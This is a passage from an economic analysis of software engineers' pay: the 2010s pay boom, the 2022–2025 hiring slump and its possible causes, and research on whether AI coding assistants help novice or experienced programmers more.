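Software fits the second condition very well, since serving one more user costs almost nothing. Suppose two engineers could each improve the system that places advertisements on a website, one raising revenue by 0.10% and the other by 0.11%. At a company with $100 million in annual revenue, the better engineer brings in $10,000 a year more than the other. At a company with $100 billion, the same difference in skill is worth $10 million a year, so the pay ceiling there is far higher.

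A large audience for software did not always bring programmers high pay. Google already had an enormous audience by 2009, when *Why programmers are not paid in proportion to their productivity* observed that salaries at any one company usually fell within a fairly small range, even though the best programmers were orders of magnitude more productive than average. The article cites one explanation from the programmer and writer Joel Spolsky, that productivity varies less within a company than across the profession because somebody ten times better than their colleagues tends to leave. A singer in Rosen's model sells directly to the public, whereas an employed engineer gains from writing a better program only if the employer has some reason to share its value.

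Luu gives the example of Epic Systems, a software company in Madison, Wisconsin, whose founder had an estimated net worth of $3.6 billion. Google, which has an office in the same city, paid a typical developer well over twice as much as Epic did. Companies that design chips also sell the same engineering work many times, but Luu found that senior engineers at Intel and Qualcomm earned less than half as much as those at Google or Facebook.

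There were also too many well-paid engineers for them all to be superstars. Luu roughly estimates that the high-paying companies employed a few hundred thousand of a few million American programmers. Even with perfect hiring, these companies could not have filled all their jobs from the top 1%, and Luu thinks their median engineer was probably only a bit better than the median programmer.

Rosen's model better explains pay differences within those companies. One Uber engineer whom managers ranked among the very best received a year-end award of €190,000 in cash and stock, against a target of around €62,000 for the role. Luu says it was not uncommon for a high performer to make more than a million dollars a year. The model explains why such engineers could be worth that much, but it doesn't explain why a new graduate got $170,000.

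### Rival offers

Luu attributes the rise in pay to a bidding war that Facebook started. Facebook had stayed out of the no-poach agreements and paid more than the companies that had joined them. Once the agreements ended, Google and others had to come close to Facebook's offers or lose people. Facebook then raised its pay again. When it stopped making new employees wait before their first stock vested, Google did the same within weeks, and the change spread through the industry.

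Orosz saw the same thing from the employer's side. Between 2016 and 2018, Uber reset its European pay to match the highest-paying technology firms on the continent, and its packages were then almost identical to Facebook's in London. Many of the people Uber wanted already had an offer from Facebook or Google.

Comparing pay across locations is a better test than these accounts of who copied whom. Luu reports that Google paid roughly the same in Colorado as in Silicon Valley, and that companies would match Silicon Valley offers even in Pittsburgh, where the cost of living is much lower. Google paid much less in London, even though London is expensive. If pay depended only on how much an engineer's code was worth to Google, it should have been about the same in London as in Colorado. An engineer in Pittsburgh can credibly threaten to move to California and work for a competitor, while one in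 London would need a visa to do so.

This is one industry insider's account, and nobody has measured how much of the boom the bidding caused. Matthew Gibson's comparison of firms found that salaries recovered by about 6% after the agreements ended, far too little to double anyone's pay, though his early estimates for stock were larger. Luu probably goes too far in calling the high level of pay arbitrary on the grounds that Facebook might never have existed or Mark Zuckerberg might have chosen a different pay policy. Facebook could keep raising its offers only because each engineer's work reached so many users, and a company with a low pay ceiling would have had to stop. But pay at Epic and the chip designers suggests that without rival bids, pay can stay well below the ceiling for a long time.

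### Share prices and cheap capital

Rising share prices made the boom larger. They turned ordinary offers into enormous ones for people who happened to join at the right time, and they let companies promise high pay without spending cash. But they can't fully explain the boom, because some of the highest-paying employers gave no stock. Netflix and hedge funds paid their engineers entirely in cash, and in the largest hedge fund packages Orosz examined, the bonus was nearly twice the annual salary.

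The effect of cheap capital on pay is harder to assess. The US central bank held its main interest rate near zero from late 2008 until late 2015, and again from March 2020 until March 2022. Low rates make distant profits more valuable today. A million dollars due in ten years is worth about $905,000 now at an interest rate of 1%, but about $614,000 at 5%. Investors therefore pay more for a startup that may not make money for a decade, and the startup spends much of what it raises on engineers. Established companies then face more competition for their staff.

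The timing of interest rate changes only partly fits the boom in pay. Rates were already near zero in 2009 and 2010, when programmers' pay was flat. They rose to about 2.4% between late 2015 and the end of 2018, while Uber was raising its pay packages to match Facebook's. Cheap capital probably mattered most at the very end of the boom, when capital was cheapest.

### Where the new programmers came from

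High pay drew many people into computing. American colleges awarded about 43,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2010–11 and about 105,000 in 2020–21, according to the Department of Education. The response was slow, as in the cobweb model. Luu cites Eric Roberts's finding that enrollment did not regain its dot-com peak until 2014, and students who enrolled that year graduated in about 2018.

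Coding bootcamps, private courses that teach programming in a few months, were a faster route than a degree and mostly attracted people changing careers. Course Report, a directory of bootcamps, counted roughly 2,000 graduates in 2013 and 23,000 in 2019. The 2019 figure was about a quarter of the number of new computer science graduates, though a bootcamp teaches only a small part of what a degree covers.

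Immigration could not expand in the same way. The H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, is limited to 85,000 a year for private employers, including 20,000 for people with American graduate degrees. Employers filed about 124,000 applications in the spring of 2013 and 236,000 in the spring of 2016, so the government chose among them by lottery. Around two-thirds of approved petitions late in the decade were for computing jobs. If the same share of new visas went to computing workers, about 56,000 of them received one each year, which was more than the number of new computer science graduates at the start of the decade and about half the number at the end.

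Many foreign technology workers went to California. John and Carnoy, in *Race and gender trends in computer science in the Silicon Valley*, found that in 2015 foreign workers made up 24% of the region's technology workforce, compared with 11% nationally. Silicon Valley had 2% of America's full-time workers but 10% of its programmers.

This growth in supply explains much of why the national average rose so little, but it is less obvious why pay at the top didn't fall. Luu was puzzled by this because programming has few of the barriers that protect other well-paid professions. Doctors must complete medical school and residency, and lawyers at leading firms usually need an expensive degree from a prestigious school. Programmers need no license, and some of Luu's colleagues had degrees in philosophy or no degree at all. *Programmers Should Plan For Lower Pay* starts from the same puzzle and draws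 the natural conclusion stated in its title.

One possible answer is that new programmers competed mainly for ordinary jobs. The best-paying companies had difficult interviews, and Orosz says that for senior posts they wanted people who had already worked on similarly large systems. Hardly anyone could get that experience outside such companies. A bootcamp graduate added to the supply of programmers immediately but would need years to become able to run a payment system for a hundred million users, if they ever did.

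### Skills that go out of date

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), by the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray, gives another reason why more graduates may not end a shortage. It uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how much the skills employers asked for changed in each occupation. Those skills changed especially fast in technical jobs, including computing. Graduates in computer science and engineering started out earning much more than other graduates, but their advantage shrank quickly as they gained experience. An earlier version of the paper put the decline at more than half in the first ten years.

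In their model, workers gain skills by learning and lose the value of old ones as they become obsolete. For example, a hypothetical new programmer starts with 60 points of useful skill, and a new graduate in a slower-changing field starts with 40. Each year, the programmer's existing skill loses 10% of its value as tools change, the other graduate's loses 5%, and both learn 5 points' worth of new skill. After five years the programmer has about 56 points and the other graduate about 54, so the programmer's lead has shrunk from 20 points to about 2.

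Under these conditions, a large stock of experienced programmers with current skills does not build up. Employers have to keep finding people who know the new tools, often recent graduates. Deming and Noray also found that technical graduates tended to leave fast-changing occupations as they got older, which reduces the supply further.

The 2020 Levels.fyi analysis fits this pattern. Pay rose with experience at first, but not beyond 15 years, and median pay was lower for those with more than 18 years. However, the analysis doesn't follow the same people over time. Some of the best-paid engineers become managers and leave the group, and older engineers may work for companies that pay less.

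Pay kept rising steeply for engineers who moved up the levels. Reaching staff engineer took about nine years on average, and fewer than one in ten engineers with a standardized level were at staff level or above. Experience paid well in the 2010s if it led to designing systems and directing other people's work, but years spent using a particular programming tool were worth much less once employers switched to another.

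### The hiring surge of 2020 and 2021

When the Covid pandemic moved shopping, meetings and entertainment online in 2020, technology companies hired as though the change would last. Facebook grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 72,000 at the end of 2021, and Alphabet from about 119,000 to 156,500. Nationally, the number of developers and testers rose by more than 10% between May 2019 and May 2021. In May 2022 BLS counted 1,534,790 developers, 170,000 more than a year earlier. Their average wage rose almost 10% over that year, to $132,930, but inflation offset nearly all of the increase.

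Startups also competed for engineers. The introduction to Orosz's *The Tech Hiring Market* (2021), a guest post in the newsletter Newcomer, reported that investors were valuing young software companies at $1 billion or more before they had $10 million in annual revenue, while engineers' salaries rose sharply.

Remote work also made more engineers available to these companies. The head of mobile engineering at a private American technology firm told Orosz that he could hire staff-level engineers in Europe for $180,000 a year. He said they were as good as his engineers in the San Francisco area, who cost between $400,000 and $600,000, and that he already had approval for a major hiring spree.

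## The hiring slump of 2022 to 2024

Demand for new programmers began to fall sharply in the spring of 2022. The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of US software development postings, set to 100 on February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic. The index more than doubled in two years, then fell 74% in a little over three years.

| Date | Index | |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2020 | 100 | Baseline |
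| February 28, 2022 | 233.8 | Peak |
| November 30, 2022 | about 143 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | about 79 | |
| February 7, 2025 | 66.0 | |
| May 17, 2025 | 61.1 | Low |
| February 27, 2026 | 71.0 | |
| October 2026 (average) | 79.4 | |
| Mid-November 2026 | 81.6 | Latest |

Most of these values come from Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026* (2026), a data review by a company that sells programming courses. The February 2025 figure comes from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, and the February 2026 figure comes from a later FRED release. Pallás's *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) dates the peak and calculates that postings had already fallen 39% by the day ChatGPT came out.

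Software job postings fell much further than those in other fields. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) compared postings in February 2025 with those five years earlier. Postings for all jobs were up 10%, but they were down 7% in banking and finance, 19% in marketing and 34% in software development.

Layoffs followed, with Meta cutting 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and Alphabet announcing 12,000 cuts in January 2023. Technology layoffs rose 60% between 2022 and 2023, according to TechSpot's *How a little-known tax change sparked a tech layoff surge*. Industry tallies in Quartz put the total from the start of 2023 to mid-2025 at more than half a million people, though many were not engineers.

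Even so, most programmers kept their jobs, and the slump mainly hurt people who needed a new one. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell only 2% in 2024 and was still 19% above its 2019 level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US tech hiring freeze continues* (2025). Hiring fell much more. LinkedIn's hiring rate for software engineers went from about double its 2016 average in late 2021 to 7% below that average in December 2025.

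### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising its main interest rate on March 16, 2022, about two weeks after postings peaked. The rate rose from 0.08% to 5.33% in roughly a year and a half.

Higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, so they can turn a worthwhile software project into a losing one. For example, a company might expect $1 million spent on engineers now to bring in $1.15 million in five years. At an interest rate of 1%, that income is worth $1.09 million today, so the company hires the engineers. At 5%, it is worth only $0.90 million, so the company drops the project.

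The timing of the Fed's interest rate increases fits the slump, but only loosely. Postings on Indeed peaked before the first increase, perhaps because companies and investors expected it. On ZipRecruiter, another job site, technology postings peaked at more than 1.9 million in May 2022 and fell to 1.3 million by October. Recruiting News Network notes that this decline began in June, around the time the Fed first raised rates by 0.75 percentage points.

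Comparing cities gives better evidence that the wider economy mattered. Between early 2020 and early 2025, technology postings fell 28% in Austin, where other postings rose 11%, and 51% in Boston, where other postings fell 8%. Indeed Hiring Lab found that across large American cities, technology postings tended to fall more where other postings were weaker, which suggests that part of the slump had nothing to do with technology.

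But interest rates can't be the whole explanation. Rates also rose between 2015 and 2018, though by much less, and software pay kept booming. The Fed cut rates by a full percentage point in late 2024, yet software postings were still falling the next spring. Stanford researchers have tested the effect of interest rates more directly, but on young workers' employment rather than total postings.

### The correction of over-hiring

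Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, as Mark Zuckerberg admitted to employees when he announced Meta's first big layoffs.

A correction like this can stop hiring altogether, even at a company that still wants to grow. For example, a firm with 100 engineers that loses 10 a year and wants to add 10 normally hires 20. In a boom year it hires 40 and ends up with 130 engineers instead of 110. If it then returns to its original plan, it wants 120 the following year. Ten engineers leave, which brings it to 120, so it posts no jobs and lays nobody off.

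If other firms have stopped hiring too, perhaps only five engineers leave. The firm then has five more than it needs, and a year later it needs to hire 10 people instead of 20. Fewer resignations mean fewer vacancies everywhere, which helps explain how postings could fall by three-quarters while employment barely changed.

The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that hiring of all kinds at twelve big technology companies peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level. At early-stage startups, it peaked at 71% above. Both crashed in early 2023. This over-hiring also helps explain why software job postings fell further than those in marketing or sales. Software postings had more than doubled, which happened in no other field the Pragmatic Engineer examined, although banking came close.

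This explanation is weaker for 2025 and 2026. In the example, hiring returns to normal within a few years, but by June 2026 hiring at those twelve companies was 25% below its 2019 level, and engineering hiring was 11% below. Some firms may have taken longer to correct. The payments company Block, for example, more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and did not announce its 4,000 layoffs until February 2026.

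### The Section 174 tax rule

Section 174 of the US tax code covers the cost of research, which for tax purposes includes developing software. A company used to be able to subtract the whole cost from its taxable income in the year it spent the money, but the 2017 tax law ended this for tax years beginning after December 31, 2021. Companies then had to spread the cost of domestic research over five years and foreign research over 15, starting from the middle of the first year (IRS, *Rev. Proc. 2025-28*, 2025). For domestic research, they deducted 10% of the cost in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth.

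The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives the example of a small company with $1 million in revenue that spends $1 million on engineers. In 2021 it had no taxable profit. In 2022 it could deduct only $100,000 of that spending, which left a taxable profit of $900,000. At the 21% corporate rate, it owed $189,000, about the cost of one engineer. If its engineers had worked abroad, it could have deducted only about $33,000 and would have owed $203,000.

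The rule mainly changed when companies paid tax. If this company's spending stays the same, deductions from earlier years build up until its total reaches $1 million again in the sixth year. But a startup with little cash may not survive that long. Many companies were also unprepared because they expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect. Rebecca Lester of Stanford says in SIEPR's *American innovation got slammed* that Congress "put it in simply to make the math work."

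Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, measured the effect by comparing two groups of American public companies. The new rule already applied to companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, but not to those whose year ended between September and November. Companies under the new rule cut research and development spending by 4.5% on average relative to those still under the old one. The most research-intensive companies cut it by 11.6%, or $18 billion in total. Companies short of cash cut research, while those with enough cash largely maintained it and spent less on share buybacks and equipment.

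Hiring may have fallen by more than spending, which is what the study measures, because a company that wants slightly fewer engineers can stop hiring entirely. The study also leaves out private startups, which were probably among the most vulnerable companies. However, its results count against the argument in Quartz that the rule contributed to deep cuts to teams at Microsoft and Meta, which had plenty of cash.

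An American tax rule also cannot explain a slump in other countries. Poleg found in *Software job postings across countries* that in August 2026 software postings were still below their 2020 level in most of the countries compared, with Australia the main exception.

In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, for tax years beginning after 2024. It also let small businesses apply the change back to 2022. Software postings had started to recover about seven weeks before the law passed, so it may have helped the recovery but probably didn't start it.

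### Offshoring and record graduating classes

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that American companies hired heavily abroad in these years, especially in Europe and India. Remote work had made cheaper foreign engineers easier to employ, and each job that companies filled abroad could mean one fewer posting in the United States.

The evidence that offshoring caused the slump is thin. If companies had mainly been moving jobs, software postings should have risen sharply elsewhere, but they fell in most of the countries Poleg compared. India is the most likely exception. Postings there for all occupations were 84% above their pre-pandemic level in July 2026, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026), though technology hiring was weakening. The tax rule also discouraged offshoring, and still does, because companies must spread the cost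 of foreign research over 15 years. Offshoring more plausibly slowed the American recovery than started the slump.

Computer science graduating classes kept growing through 2025, the usual delayed effect of a boom. The extra graduates made each remaining job harder to get, especially since they were competing with experienced people who had just lost their jobs. SignalFire found that the number of experienced candidates per technology opening was the highest in the past decade. The growth in graduates can't explain why employers advertised fewer jobs, because a larger supply should, if anything, make engineers cheaper and encourage hiring.

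### Why the totals can't show AI's effect

ChatGPT came out nine months after software postings peaked. By then, 53% of the eventual fall had happened, according to Pallás. By August 2023, when the postings index was at about 79, nearly 90% of it had. Indeed Hiring Lab describes the use of generative AI as still in its infancy in the first half of that year. Most employers had not yet adopted these tools, so the tools can't have caused most of the decline.

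AI could still have held back a recovery after the fall. Postings may have been at 66 in early 2025 because AI kept them from recovering to, say, 90, or because high interest rates and overstaffing kept them low and AI made no difference. We can't tell which from the index alone. Indeed's researchers make a similar point, that AI may have prevented a rebound even if it did not cause the original fall. They also found that from late 2023 to mid-2025, technology postings moved roughly in line with those for jobs that AI can do little of, such as nursing and construction. This suggests that any extra damage from AI was small, unless technology postings would otherwise have recovered faster than nursing postings.

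Comparing occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do, doesn't show whether AI caused the slump either. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the most exposed occupations generally lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026. But their decline began before ChatGPT was released, and they generally recovered the most between May 2025 and May 2026. Software postings rose almost 15% in roughly the sixteen months after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while postings overall fell 7%. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the earlier fall or that agents caused this rise.

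The rise in experience requirements matches AI's timing more closely. The share of technology postings asking for at least five years of experience rose from 37% in mid-2022 to 42% in mid-2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025). The increase began in early 2023, just after layoffs had put many experienced engineers on the market, so employers could be choosy. But hiring was also weak in marketing and human resources, and employers there did not start asking for more experience.

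Employers' explanations are unreliable too. Block's founder said AI made its 2026 layoffs possible, but he said little about how fast the company had grown. New York State asks companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports that only one company, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers, had said yes by late May 2026.

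Separating AI's effect from the other causes requires comparing workers who faced the same economy but differed in how easily AI could do their work. Raymond and Dillon, for example, estimate that contraction across whole occupations explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring.

### Which engineers became easy to hire

By December 2022, more than 30 hiring managers had told Gergely Orosz about the market, and they found it easier to hire in almost all regions (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Is there a drop in software engineer job openings, globally?*). The Pragmatic Engineer reported that by 2025, companies hiring remotely could get better engineers than before for 10 to 15% less. Fortune (2026) described technology companies hiring experienced workers at entry-level pay.

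Job postings fell most for engineers who specialized in a common programming tool. Between early 2020 and early 2025, postings for software engineers fell 49%, and those for Java, Android, iOS and web developers each fell by more than 60%. Postings for machine learning engineers, who build AI systems, rose 59% over the same period, although they ended it 47% below their 2022 peak. The median advertised salary for machine learning engineers was $260,000 in 2024.

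After 2022, postings for senior and management jobs in technology fell at a similar rate to those for standard and junior jobs. In February 2025, senior and management postings were 19% below their level five years earlier, while standard and junior postings were 34% below, but that gap opened during the boom, when senior postings grew faster. The recovery has favored senior engineers much more clearly. Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026.

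The best engineers remained hard to hire. In 2025, startups trying to recruit senior engineers from well-regarded companies found that the best candidates often had competing offers. In 2026, a manager at an American startup told The Pragmatic Engineer that two senior positions had been open for months and that the only good candidates had come through personal contacts. Other managers complained of huge numbers of unqualified applicants and AI-written applications, while experienced engineers said they struggled to get interviews. Some of those vacancies probably stayed open because employers could not identify the good engineers among their applicants, even when enough had applied.

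## The first AI coding assistants and their larger gains for novices

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, appeared during the hiring boom. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, launched a limited preview in June 2021 and opened it to everyone a year later for $10 a month. Early studies suggested that Copilot helped less experienced programmers most, and many people concluded that AI would narrow the gap between weak and strong programmers. Many still believe this, although coding agents have since overtaken assistants like Copilot.

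### How autocomplete worked

OpenAI trained the model behind Copilot on a large amount of public code. The model predicted what was likely to come next in a program, much as a phone predicts the next word of a message. Copilot ran inside the programmer's code editor and suggested anything from the rest of a line to a whole block of code. The programmer could accept, change or ignore each suggestion.

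Suppose a programmer needs code that counts the working days between two dates. The programmer types a short description in plain English, and Copilot proposes the ten or so lines needed. Without Copilot, the programmer would have written those lines from memory, or searched for and adapted an example from a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Somebody who has written such code many times saves only some typing, while a beginner also avoids having to search for an example.

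The suggestion might contain a mistake, such as omitting public holidays, and the early Copilot did not run the program to check. It also did little for the rest of an engineer's job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides software production into six stages, from lines of code to finished releases, and places autocomplete only at the first.

### The 56% experiment

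The best-known number from this period comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simplified web server, a program that received a request for a page and sent back either the page or an error code, but never connected to a network. They were timed until their program passed all twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

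Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the experiment showed that Copilot helped, but the size of the gain remained uncertain. Participants guessed that it cut the time by about 35%.

Every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than this one, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. Google's randomized trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), estimated the gain at about 21%.

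The task probably explains much of the difference. A small web server is a standard exercise, so the training data probably contained many similar programs. Participants worked alone, had almost no existing code to understand and did not have to write their own tests. The study did not measure the quality of the finished servers. Most participants lived in India or Pakistan and earned far less than American engineers. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

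Coding also made up nearly all of the task. For an engineer who spends 11% to 29% of the week coding, the same percentage saving in coding time allows only about 7% to 19% more work.

The evidence that less experienced programmers gained more was weak. The estimated time saved fell by about eight minutes for each extra year of programming experience, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Peng and colleagues also tested eight characteristics at once on 70 people, which makes a chance finding more likely. They still suggested that such tools could help people move into software careers.

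### Experiments at three companies

Better evidence came from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025). They analyzed experiments that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer ran on 4,867 of their own developers in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot before the others. The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are batches of code changes, each roughly one finished task, that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

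Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and those who used Copilot accepted only about a quarter of its suggestions. Because many invited developers didn't use Copilot, comparing them all with uninvited developers would understate its effect on users. Cui and colleagues therefore divided the difference in output by the difference in Copilot use. For example, if an invitation raises average output by 10% and the share of people using Copilot by 40 percentage points, the estimated gain for those extra users is about 25%.

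Using Copilot increased completed pull requests by an estimated 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. At Microsoft, reviewers approved slightly more of the code than before. At Accenture, attempts to turn the code into a working program failed more often.

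Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Cui and colleagues divided its developers in half in three different ways.

| Developers divided by | Gain in pull requests, lower half | Gain in pull requests, upper half | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 21% |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 13% |
| Output before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 65% |

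The less experienced group gained more every time, but researchers usually want the probability in the last column to be below 5%. The result is clearer when employees are compared by whether they were offered Copilot, regardless of whether they used it. The offer raised newer employees' output by about 15% and had no measurable effect on the rest, and this difference was statistically significant. Part of the difference arose because newer employees were more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it.

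Time at Microsoft is also a poor measure of skill. A programmer with twenty years of experience who joined last year counts as a newcomer, and probably gets more help from Copilot because the company's code is unfamiliar. The gap was smallest for previous output, which is arguably the best of the three measures of skill, although it also depends on how much of a person's job is coding.

### Maintainers who coded more and managed less

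In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied how Copilot changed the mix of work people do on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, answer questions, and sort through bug reports. GitHub gave free Copilot access to maintainers of highly ranked projects, without telling them the ranking formula. Maintainers just above and just below the cutoff should therefore have been very similar, apart from the free access.

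Among maintainers near the cutoff, free access raised coding's share of activity by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44%, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, from about 40%. Maintainers also worked with far fewer people. The shifts were larger for maintainers with fewer followers and less time on GitHub, which Hoffmann and colleagues treated as signs of lower ability.

These figures are shares of the actions GitHub records in public projects, though they are often read as changes in working time. Ten minutes spent on a bug report and a day spent on new code can each count as one action.

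The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Only about 16% of the eligible maintainers near the cutoff ever used Copilot. If these users had started at the average and then given up project management completely, the overall share of project management would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not 10. A maintainer's work may also have changed when colleagues on the same project used Copilot, or the estimate may be too high.

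Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found a different pattern in Microsoft's open-source projects. They compared programming languages the 2021 preview supported with languages it did not, in a difference-in-differences design. The least experienced contributors made 43.5% more commits (small saved changes to the code). The most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more code.

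Both findings could be right. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of giving a maintainer the tool, while Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of giving it to a project's other contributors too. Copilot gives experts more time to code until novices who also use it submit more code for them to review.

### The expectation of a smaller skill gap

Other studies seemed to confirm that novices gained most. *Generative AI and labour productivity* found that an in-house assistant at the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised code output by more than 50%, but the gains were statistically significant only among junior staff. A review of such studies, *AI and jobs* (2025), described generative AI as a "skill equalizer" for narrow programming tasks.

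In February 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements also reported larger productivity gains in software development for junior developers, at 21–67%, than for senior ones, at 7–26% (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*).

If pay follows output, larger gains for novices lower the skill premium. Suppose a junior developer finishes 10 tasks a month and a senior one finishes 15. Under the Microsoft estimates by job level, an AI assistant raises the junior's output to 14 and the senior's to about 16. The senior's lead shrinks from 50% to about 15%.

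Many people who held this view thought it was good news for beginners. According to Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, Frank Nagle, one of Hoffmann's coauthors, argued that AI helps junior workers build skills and take on more responsibility sooner. Nagle said companies that stop hiring junior workers are thinking short-term.

### Did novices really gain more?

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to millions of contributions on GitHub. They found that newer programmers used AI more. They expected this to narrow productivity gaps, other things being equal, but later revised that view.

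The version that *Science* published in 2026 instead reported that only experienced programmers became more productive, even though they used AI for 27% of their code and less experienced programmers used it for 37%. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti said in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

This study was not an experiment, so it is weaker evidence that AI caused the difference. But it covered the everyday work of about 160,000 developers up to the end of 2024. The two groups of novices may have fared so differently because junior employees at Microsoft have colleagues who catch bad suggestions, while a beginner working alone on GitHub may not.

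Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested whether the same programmers remained the most successful. They measured success by how many other pieces of software came to rely on a programmer's work. Some programmers did consistently better than others, and this advantage mattered about as much after ChatGPT's release as before. The margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

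Novices in companies probably gained more than experienced developers from autocomplete on routine coding. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a later trial by the research group METR, also found that AI helped less on work developers already knew well.

### Why higher output need not change pay

A larger percentage gain for weaker programmers can still leave them further behind. Suppose two developers finish 10 and 20 tasks a month. With the Microsoft gains of 33% and 24% for developers with low and high previous output, they would finish 13.3 and 24.8. The ratio between them would fall from 2 to 1.9, but the difference would grow from 10 tasks to 11.5. If each task is worth as much as before, the stronger developer's pay ceiling would rise, because it depends on how much more that person brings in.

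Novices and experts also do different tasks. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024) reports on a Singapore government trial in which coding time fell by 33% for junior developers and 22% on average. It attributes the juniors' larger saving largely to their having more repetitive work, such as writing simple tests. A senior developer given the same work might have saved just as much time, so the result is weak evidence of whether a junior with Copilot could do a senior's job.

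Employers may not want more novices just because each one is more productive. A firm with six juniors who each finish 10 tasks a month gets 60 tasks done. If Copilot raises that to 14 tasks each, a little over four juniors can do the same work. The firm has a reason to keep all six only if it wants 24 more tasks a month now that each one costs less. That depends on the elasticity of demand. None of these experiments measured that elasticity, hiring, or pay. Gambacorta and colleagues warned that AI could reduce entry-level opportunities, because junior jobs may contain more work that it can automate.

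A tool could lower experts' pay by letting novices do the work that had made those experts scarce, as handheld scanners did to inventory clerks. Autocomplete could not do most of that work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it raised the number of lines developers wrote by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by only 10%, because the stages after writing code had become the bottleneck. Senior engineers do much of the reviewing and planning at those stages, so faster coding could have made their time more valuable.

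Autocomplete also needed a programmer at the keyboard, so a firm could not use it to replace its juniors entirely. But a senior engineer can give the coding agents that spread from early 2025 a whole task of the kind that used to go to a junior developer. Novices' larger gains from autocomplete are therefore a poor guide to what they will earn.

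## Economic models of when automation raises or lowers the value of expertise

Coding agents do far more of a programmer's job than autocomplete did, but this could make programmers either more or less valuable. Economic models predict opposite effects because they focus on different factors: which tasks the machine takes over, how much more software customers would buy at a lower price, which stage of production is the bottleneck, and who asks whom for help.

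### Which tasks the machine takes over

Autor and Thompson built a model to explain why computers raised the pay of accounting clerks and lowered the pay of inventory clerks. In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks that one person must do, so a worker has to be able to do the hardest task that hasn't been automated. Anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not the other way round.

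Suppose a job consists of three tasks, which 90, 50 and 10 out of every 100 workers can do. Only the ten who can do all three qualify. Automating one task can raise or lower their pay, depending on which task it is. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the same ten people qualify, but they spend more of their time on the harder tasks and produce more, so their pay rises. If the machine takes over the hardest task instead, fifty people qualify. Some of them enter the job, so employment grows and competition lowers pay.

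In the full model, automation moves from easy tasks to hard ones. An expert's pay rises as machines take over the easier work, then drops suddenly to the unskilled wage when they take over the hardest task in the expert's job, because anyone can do what is left. A profession could therefore benefit from automation for years before being badly hurt by it.

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not assume well-paid work is expert work, so they used the vocabulary of official job descriptions. Specialists invent words for things they often discuss, so a rare word that appears mainly in one field, such as "elasticity", is a sign of expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in journalism, law and medicine, so it counts for less. A task's score is the average for the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

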